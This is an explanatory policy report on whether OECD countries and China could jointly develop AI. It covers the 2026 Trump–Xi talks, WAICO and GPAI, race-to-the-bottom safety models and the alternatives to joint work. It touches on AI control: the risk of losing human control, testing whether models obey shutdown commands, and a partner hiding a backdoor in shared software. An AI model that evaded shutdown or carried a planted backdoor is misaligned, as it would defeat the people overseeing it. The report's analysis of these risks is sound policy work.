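# Joint AI development between OECD countries and China: when it could work and how it would have to be set up

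## What joint AI development means and where relations stood in late 2026

Joint AI development between OECD countries and China means institutions or governments on both sides building artificial intelligence systems, software tools or tests together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) consists mostly of rich democracies, and China is not a member. The smallest joint projects are research papers with, for example, one author in Toronto and another in Beijing, and these appear all the time. The largest would be a shared laboratory that trains the most capable models, which so far exists only in proposals.

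Governments and journalists use "cooperation" broadly, even for statements that commit nobody to any work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. In coordination, parties state shared aims and pursue them separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed that they intended to guide AI towards good uses, each in its own way. In collaboration, parties carry out one piece of work together, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes (government bodies that test AI models) did when they ran a joint testing exercise. Joint development is a kind of collaboration. As a rough test, a proposal offers only coordination if one side's work could continue almost unchanged after the other side stopped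 taking part.

### Forms of joint development

The forms of joint development below are ordered from shallowest to deepest. Depth means how much each partner hands over that it cannot take back, and how badly the work would suffer if a partner left.

1. Co-written papers. Researchers exchange ideas, drafts and some code, then publish the result for everyone. American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries, as Bucknall and colleagues report, and in 2017 China passed the UK as the Americans' largest foreign partner. Most American research on AI safety still has no foreign co-author at all.
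2. Shared open models and tools. Anyone may download an open-weight model, so it crosses borders without an agreement. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his team had fought off a cyberattack with a Chinese open model after the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That was use of a Chinese model, which is less than joint development. The work becomes joint when people on both sides write code for the same tool or improve the same model.
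3. Joint testing. The partners agree on a test, run it on one or more models and compare what they find. Each can learn how the other's model behaves without receiving a copy of it.
4. A jointly funded project with a fixed aim. The partners sign an agreement, contribute money, equipment or staff, and stop when they have delivered the thing they set out to make. Outside AI the usual example is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France.
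5. A common laboratory for frontier models. Staff from both sides work in one institution, on computers they share, and the institution holds the finished model.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. To train one, a developer uses many thousands of specialised chips to run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers. Software repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the network's output, and their final values are the model's weights. Running the finished model, called inference, also requires chips, but far fewer for any single task than training.

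The ingredients differ greatly in what a developer gives up by sharing them. Model weights are stored in a file, so a developer who gives a partner a copy still has a working model but permanently loses exclusive use of it. The developer cannot recall the copy, and anyone who holds it and has enough chips can run the model or retrain it for another purpose.

Data can also be copied without loss, but privacy and copyright law cover much of it, and some of it is secret. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, because the test material can itself contain information that governments keep secret.

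By contrast, partners have to divide compute, the computing power used for training or inference, because while one is using a chip the other can't. The owner can lend compute remotely and cut off access the same day, which makes it easier to take back than anything else on the list. But US chip controls increasingly cover rented access as well as the chips themselves.

People present both problems, because their time is scarce, as compute is, and what they learn from one another spreads and can't be taken back. Knowledge from Microsoft Research Asia, which the American company set up in 1998, spread in several directions. A team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that made it practical to train networks with many more layers, and developers everywhere benefited. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese company that develops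 open models. Observers may see that record as a success or a leak, depending mostly on their point of view. A joint frontier laboratory would be harder to set up than a jointly written test, mostly because the laboratory would mix all four ingredients every day, while the test needs little more than some people and some data.

### Who the parties are

The OECD has no common China policy, so its member countries cannot sign an agreement as a single partner. The United States has the leading AI companies, writes the chip rules that often constrain other countries' projects, and holds its own talks with Beijing. The European Union funds research and makes market rules for its members, including the AI Act, but national governments still issue export licences and finance most universities. A European project may therefore need consent from both the EU and a national government. Japan, Korea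 and Australia are military allies of the United States but also trade heavily with China. Canada is an American ally too, but it trades far more with the United States than with China.

These governments also do not all share Washington's position. Pax Silica, an initiative that Washington began in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths and, implicitly, to reduce reliance on China. By late 2026 Japan, Korea, Australia, the UK, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the EU itself had signed. France and Spain had not, and Canada took part only as an observer. Because Pax Silica concerns supply chains, whether a government has signed is a poor guide to how it treats a joint research project.

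China also has several kinds of party: ministries, state universities, and companies that release open-weight models. Its government takes a fairly consistent position across them. At a UN dialogue in July 2026, Chinese officials presented low-cost open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, while the American side argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Beijing also wants looser chip controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi Jinping's main requests in Washington that September.

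### The diplomatic record, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi. Officials from the two governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems. That would be a much wider promise, because a human can control the final decision while relying on warnings and options that an AI system has prepared.

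Donald Trump and Xi then met three times between May and November 2026, first in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several hostile moves around that visit, including a White House memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. A commentary published by Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were more guarded about the newly announced consultation channels.

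The September meeting produced a more definite proposal. Before it, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held talks in Geneva before Trump returned to office. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The two presidents were further apart in public. Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi, standing beside Trump, spoke of a responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control".

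Two days after that, both governments issued statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, discuss risks and benefits, and hold a dialogue on AI in November, and described the one-page Chinese text as light on details. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". American officials have since shortened this to SI, so the term is likely to mean ordinary AI in their documents.

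The leaders' third meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen, lasted an hour and came three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. It seems to have produced no agreed text on AI, and accounts differ even on the key phrase. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "joint guardrails" and notes that he offered no details; the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

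The most specific claim came a day later, from the American side alone. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he limited this to "major" military actions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is narrower, since most military uses of AI fall short of a major operation. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

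Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nothing they have agreed on AI so far is joint development. The incident channel is meant for passing messages, though it could be valuable and, if it works, might build some of the trust that a joint project needs.

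### The organisations

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives WAICO's aims as international cooperation and global governance on AI "for the benefit of all humanity". The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, South Africa and Serbia, but no OECD member. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists eight more countries that joined soon afterwards, none of them OECD members. Membership had reached 38 by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026),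 which did not name the additional member.

WAICO formally provides for joint development. SESEC says WAICO's priorities include joint research and the joint building of open-source ecosystems, as well as training and technology exchange for developing countries. Its functions also include harmonising technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. SESEC leaves open whether this will produce real pluralism or simply spread Chinese-led standards, and notes that most members have limited technical capabilities of their own. It is early to judge, since China became the first member to ratify the agreement on 6 November and preparations for full operation were still under way.

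The nearest counterpart on the OECD side is the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began in 2020 and merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 countries and the EU as members. They include every OECD country, along with India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and a few others, but not China. Ministers and officials set GPAI's direction. It also has more than 500 experts, and its centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo help to test, pilot and scale up projects, so members can do joint work through it. A new member must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show a record of responsible AI "grounded in human rights", supply experts and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide on admission by consensus, so any one of them, including the United States, could keep China out.

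In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, as TNW reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), and neither the United States nor China signed it.

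| Arrangement | OECD countries taking part | China taking part | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | United States | Yes | Talks and notification |
| Shenzhen understanding on guardrails | United States | Yes | Shared aims, with no published text |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | Yes | Joint research and open-source tools, once it operates |
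| Global Partnership on AI | All | No | Policy work and joint projects among members |
| Paris Call | France and Canada, among others | No | Coordination on testing and incident alerts |

Each of the two bodies that provide for joint work therefore leaves out one side of the partnership. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both bodies, and an institution in one of these countries could in principle join projects in both. WAICO's council may also admit any non-member state as an observer, which would let an OECD government follow the development of WAICO's research programme without joining. What observers may do will probably depend on rules the council has not yet written. The United States and China also renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, but only for basic research. Partners who want to build something together beyond basic research will have to draft their own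 agreement.

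## Deciding whether joint development is better than competing

Drafting such an agreement makes sense only if a government expects to gain more by building with the other side than by trying to beat it. This is fairly easy to judge for a jointly written test, because both sides can keep competing everywhere else. A shared laboratory for frontier models would be worthwhile only if it replaced much of the competition, so most published arguments are about cooperation this deep. They apply much less strongly to smaller projects.

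### The case for building together

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) begins with the danger of war. If both governments believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will have permanent military supremacy, whichever falls behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Some commentators think the lagging government could disable its rival's AI without starting a full-scale war, but others dispute this.

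The argument works only if both governments hold that belief, and it's doubtful that Beijing does. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, described China's leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). They want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and care much less than American companies do about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do practically any mental task a person can. A government that doesn't expect anyone to gain a decisive lead has little reason to attack to prevent it. That could change quickly if a new model gave one side an obvious military advantage.

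Others also argue that racing weakens safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accepts the point even though it wants the United States to stay well ahead of China. Its *2028* (2026) argues that if the two countries' companies were neck and neck, they would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

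Goldstein and Salib argue that countries would lose more by agreeing to stop developing AI than nuclear powers do by agreeing to limit their missiles. A country that builds fewer missiles benefits because it can spend more on housing and hospitals. But AI is both a weapon and a civilian tool, and they expect the civilian uses to matter more. A country that gave up the weapon would also give up faster science, cures for diseases and enormous wealth.

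Unlike a missile, a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could end the race at any time by handing over a copy. But a promise to do so would not be credible, because the leader could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that stays the best in the world, so that each government knows it has the best model.

A country with few chips can't do much with a copy, however, so Goldstein and Salib would also split the compute for inference roughly equally. That is a much bigger concession than sharing a copy. Anthropic cites an estimate that, under tighter export controls, the United States would have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the two sides split all their compute evenly, the American side would give up nearly half of what it had.

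Finally, partners can pool people and money. Goldstein and Salib imagine merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments direct their AI spending to it. Sharing costs is a good reason to work with any rich partner. The argument from talent is more specific to China, since even Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese laboratories world-class.

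### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competitors come to cut corners on safety as n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses its safety effort s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A weak team can overtake a strong one by skimping on precautions when μ is small, but capability mostly decides the race when μ is large.

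The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is the level of enmity. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, with n being the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

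If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team wins and takes only the precautions its lead allows, s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team. The table gives the chance of disaster for illustrative values, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

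| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

Knowledge makes things worse because a team that learns it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that learns its rival is close feels it has to hurry. In practice, teams can't return to the ignorance in the first column, because companies publish test scores and anyone can test an open-weight model. Which of the other two columns is safer depends on enmity. In these examples, it is somewhat safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. At maximum enmity, however, private knowledge is never less safe in the model and is often safer.

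In this model, "information" means information about capability. The model does not include shared safety techniques, which would presumably reduce the risk. This could be a reason for designers of a joint test to share methods freely but be more careful with results that rank the two sides' best models.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but how much this helps depends on who is left outside. With five teams, enmity of 0.8 and no knowledge of capability, merging two teams reduces the risk only from 75% to 69%. A joint laboratory would therefore do little if several other companies kept racing. If every team merged into one, the risk in the model would fall to zero, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that full precautions always work. A real laboratory could take every precaution it knew of and still lose control of an AI system. The model is much more useful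 for judging whether a change would raise or lower the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

### A worked example

In the next example, which is also illustrative, one government values winning the race at 1, a rival's win at 0.2 (an enmity of 0.8) and a disaster at 0. The chance of disaster is 20% in a race and 10% in a joint project.

A government with an even chance of winning expects 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.48 from racing. A joint project has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so the government does better by joining if shared success is worth more than 0.48 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.53. The table repeats the calculation for a leader and a laggard, and then for a joint project that is no safer than the race.

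| Chance of winning the race | Expected value of racing | Shared success must be worth more than | The same, if the joint project is no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The leader is much harder to persuade to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, illustrate this with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent is ten miles away, but two runners who are both at the starting line should call off the race. Goldstein and Salib also acknowledge that an AI race could have "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last, which would give a side that is already winning reason to push harder.

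If the joint project is no safer than the race, cooperation can still be better for both sides because each avoids the risk of losing, but shared success has to be worth more than it would if the project were safer. If the project is more dangerous than the race, perhaps because a two-government bureaucracy makes bad decisions or leaks its models to third parties, the leader soon prefers to compete as the risk rises. If the joint project had a 30% chance of disaster, the leader would need shared success to be worth 0.96, nearly as much as winning outright.

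A lead affects how the partners must divide the benefits more than whether a deal is possible. In the safer version, the two sides' minimum requirements add up to about 1.07 whatever their chances of winning. Suppose shared success is worth 1.2 in total. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse an equal split of 0.6 each, but both sides would gain from a split of 0.8 to 0.4. Disagreement about who is ahead is a bigger obstacle. If each side believes it has an 80% chance, they need about 1.49 between them, and no division of 1.2 will satisfy both. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that the American lead was three, six or 18 months depending on whom you ask.

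### Objections from OECD countries

For many people in OECD countries, the strongest objection to joint development is that it would help an authoritarian state. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It argues that repression used to require many willing people and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain from restrictions on them, which is a reason to check its claims about their models, though the surveillance in Xinjiang is well documented.

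Goldstein and Salib's design strengthens this objection, since their laboratory would produce a separate version of its model tailored to China's politics and values. The better reply is to look at how much a given project would add to what China already has. China's police and armed forces already use AI, and Chinese companies make models not far behind the best. A joint frontier laboratory would still add a lot, because it would have the chips that Chinese developers are short of. Jointly testing whether a model obeys a shutdown command would add very little, though the risk varies by research area.

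Others worry that joint development would mean losing a useful lead. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would allow time for caution and give Washington more influence over Chinese safety practices. The race model gives this some support. When everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is 0.8, a leader 0.4 ahead takes half of all possible precautions, and one 0.8 ahead takes them all.

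The lead has to last, though. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that key technology leaks to China under the current rules and that American chips have helped Chinese developers catch up. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting loopholes and by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. A lead over China also gives an American company no time if another American company is a month behind it. In October 2026 Trump announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six large technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Without something firmer, the companies could easily use up the national lead by racing one another.

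Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenges the case for a lead by asking how Beijing would respond to an overwhelming American advantage. If Goldstein and Salib are right about preventive attack, the danger grows with the size of the lead. The argument for a lead is strongest when the lead is large enough to allow caution, too small to frighten the other side into war, and held by companies that have agreed to slow down, but these conditions are hard to meet all at once.

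A third doubt is whether either government would keep its promises. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will need huge, conspicuous facilities, and that the partners need to watch only the very best models. They cite New START, under which the United States and Russia checked limits on each other's nuclear weapons. But those checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, which suggests that an AI agreement might last only as long as the wider relationship. The size of the facilities is also becoming a less reliable safeguard, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, according to an estimate used in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, three years from now a secret project could match today's best model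 with a twenty-seventh of the compute.

The last of these objections is that joint development could concentrate power. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, warned in the Journal of Democracy that a few people in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history. A single joint laboratory could put a few people in that position. Its defenders can answer that two governments that distrust each other will watch each other closely, and that neither could use the laboratory alone. This would protect the United States and China well, but not Canada, Korea or Germany, which would face a duopoly in which they had no vote. Their governments could accept every argument for cooperation and still oppose a laboratory controlled by the two powers.

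### Objections from China

Beijing may see a joint project as another way of depending on a supplier that keeps changing the terms. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and that by December it had approved a more capable chip. Less than a year later, Washington tightened its rules again. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the administration wanted to keep China dependent on American AI technology, which conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that a shared laboratory running on American chips would stop working whenever Washington refused a licence.

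The best safeguard is to design the work so that it can continue despite such a refusal. For instance, both sides could keep full copies of the code and results, and the software could run on both Chinese and American chips. This is realistic for tests and tools, but a frontier laboratory would require the United States to put a great deal of computing power outside its own control, which its export controls are meant to prevent.

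Beijing also rejects any arrangement that would keep it behind the United States. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development worldwide while keeping the chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described the plan as a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). China has also accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly in AI. Researchers at Fudan University have examined the commercial interests behind Anthropic's proposals and the gap they see between AI companies' safety claims and what the companies stand to gain. Anthropic could be right despite its commercial interests, but a proposal will be more convincing to China if it relies on tests that Chinese researchers can repeat than if it relies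 on an American company's word.

The joint laboratory would address China's objection to coming second by giving both sides equal access to the same models. By October 2026, however, its two proponents, Salib and Goldstein, had turned to pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second, so the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also confirm China's fear that its suppliers are unreliable.

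Beijing still appears open to cooperation. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, reports that Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke that month of "a growing need" for cooperation. But Xi proposed more dialogue about risks and benefits and a common effort against misuse, which is far less than a shared frontier laboratory. If Chan is right about Chinese priorities, Beijing may be more interested in joint work on practical applications.

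### The alternatives

#### A coalition of democracies

One alternative is for democracies to develop AI together and leave China out, at least at first. Supporters differ on what this would involve. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) called for action to protect democracy and human rights. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* sets out a plan for several non-profit laboratories, independent of governments but under democratic oversight, to work together on defences against rogue AI. Having several laboratories avoids both a single point of failure and too much power in one place.

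In the 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of states. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, and defend one another. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei would make joining increasingly attractive and staying outside less so, and hopes the whole world would eventually join.

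The philosopher William MacAskill wants a single project to develop AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as unfinished work, models it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus countries important to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. This temporary monopoly would give the project time to pause, and MacAskill thinks even pauses of a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The United States would have a narrow majority of the votes, with limits on its control of the biggest decisions.

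China is not a founder in this plan because MacAskill assumes Washington would refuse to include it. It could join later, and even as a non-member it would get cheap access to some models and a share of the project's equity if it stopped training its own frontier models. MacAskill concedes that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) similarly criticizes Amodei's plan because the risks extend beyond the coalition's borders.

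The best argument for a coalition is that it is more feasible than a project with China and can expand. How far it can expand depends on its entry terms. Amodei's condition on repression would require the Chinese Communist Party to give up tools it relies on, so under that plan China would probably stay outside for a long time. MacAskill's offer to non-members would require less political change, but it would still leave China without frontier models of its own and dependent on a project that the United States largely controlled.

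#### National competition

Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins" and that regulating AI would help China. The Star reports that he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety a week after telling Xi that the two countries should cooperate more on AI. Fortune (2026) notes that the belief that a pause would give China an advantage is long-standing. That belief has a sound basis, because if one side stops alone, the other keeps going.

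But this is an argument against stopping alone, which hardly any supporter of cooperation recommends. A stronger defence of competition is that several independent developers try more ideas than one joint project would, and that no single institution ends up in control. Competition's great weakness is that it puts developers under pressure to compromise on safety. Edelman also doubts that the race drives most American policy, and thinks it is used more to justify policy after the fact.

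#### A negotiated halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. They believe developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, before somebody builds it. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping, possibly for decades.

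Their draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with less compute. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years.

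Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would deprive the world of useful capabilities, end the United States' technological lead, risk exposing secrets through inspections, and give governments new surveillance powers they could abuse. They argue that the present course is worse on this last point, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They also say people could keep using existing models and safe specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This would preserve only some of the civilian benefits, because the cures and discoveries that Goldstein and Salib hope for would come mostly from models that don't exist yet.

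They also admit that the political will is missing. However, a joint project could follow a halt, since one of the conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions is a cautious AI development project under global monitoring.

#### Separate development with shared safety rules

Governments have so far moved slowly towards developing AI separately while talking about common rules. One example is the dialogue reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports the same approach, rejecting a pause but favouring coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected no treaty from the dialogue but urged both sides to discuss the loss of human control over AI and how to moderate the speed of development.

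Coordination of this kind requires little trust because each side keeps its models, chips and secrets. But both sides keep racing, and if neither can check what the other does, a shared rule will hold only while obeying it requires little sacrifice. Supporters can fairly reply that coordination is possible now and that deeper cooperation will need a record of kept agreements to build on. A joint project on testing fits well with coordination, because two governments can't apply the same rule if they measure danger differently.

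### Facts and values

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Analysts can measure how far behind Chinese models are and whether chip controls keep them there. Inspectors can run trials to see whether they would notice a hidden data centre. Whether a joint frontier laboratory would be safer than a race is also a factual question, but nobody has run such a laboratory, so for now the answer is mostly guesswork based on other fields. Whether a country that was losing the race would attack is also a factual question that people can mostly only guess at for now.

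Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. People could still disagree about how heavily to weigh repression inside China against a lower risk of catastrophe everywhere, whether two governments should be able to make decisions this large for other countries, and how many people who might have benefited from new medicines should wait longer so that everyone is safer. Scher and colleagues answer the last question very differently from Goldstein and Salib, and a better estimate of the risk would reduce their disagreement but not resolve it.

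The result of the worked example depends on the value of shared success, which mixes the two. Fear of China can raise or lower that value. Someone who mainly fears that China will have powerful AI while the United States doesn't should value shared success highly, because it rules that out, but someone who fears China having powerful AI at all will value it much less, because under shared success China is certain to have it.

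In the example, the value a government places on shared success matters more than safety does. A government with an even chance of winning the race, which values shared success at 0.9, gains from a joint project even when the project's chance of disaster is 46%, more than twice that of the race. If it values shared success at only 0.4, it should refuse even a perfectly safe project. People who disagree this much about the value of shared success won't resolve their dispute over a joint laboratory by studying its safety plan. They may still agree on a joint safety test, because a test gives China little new power and hardly changes who is ahead.

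## Choosing what to develop together

Joint safety tests differ greatly in how much sensitive information they reveal. Testing whether a model invents facts takes little more than a list of questions with known answers, but testing whether it could cut off a city's electricity may require partners to describe how the city protects its grid. "AI safety" is therefore too broad a category to approve or refuse as a whole, and even a government that favours cooperation has to judge each proposal on its content.

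### Four questions for any proposal

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Put as questions, they are:

1. Does the work advance dangerous capabilities everywhere? Some safety techniques also make models more powerful. A government might object because it wanted those gains for itself, or because it wanted nobody to have them.
2. Does it help the rival more? The rival could benefit from the results, or from the people and equipment it gains access to along the way. This mostly worries whichever side is ahead.
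3. Does it expose sensitive information? The secrets may have nothing to do with AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak.
4. Does it give a partner an opening to do harm? A partner could hide a backdoor (a concealed way in) in shared software, or use shared computers for a purpose of its own.

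The first two questions can have different answers. A published technique that improves everyone's models equally advances capabilities everywhere without helping the rival more than anyone else. Private training from the leader's best engineers may help the rival catch up, even though it does little to advance the frontier.

Universities and companies already check their foreign partnerships, but they mostly ask who the partner is, for instance whether it has military links or appears on a sanctions list. Few of these checks consider how a particular technology works, and Bucknall and colleagues wanted to fill that gap. The two sides should answer the questions separately, because a project can be safe for one partner and risky for the other.

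### How four areas of safety research compare

Bucknall and colleagues applied their test to four areas where international cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters, and they gave no rating above moderate.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
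| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
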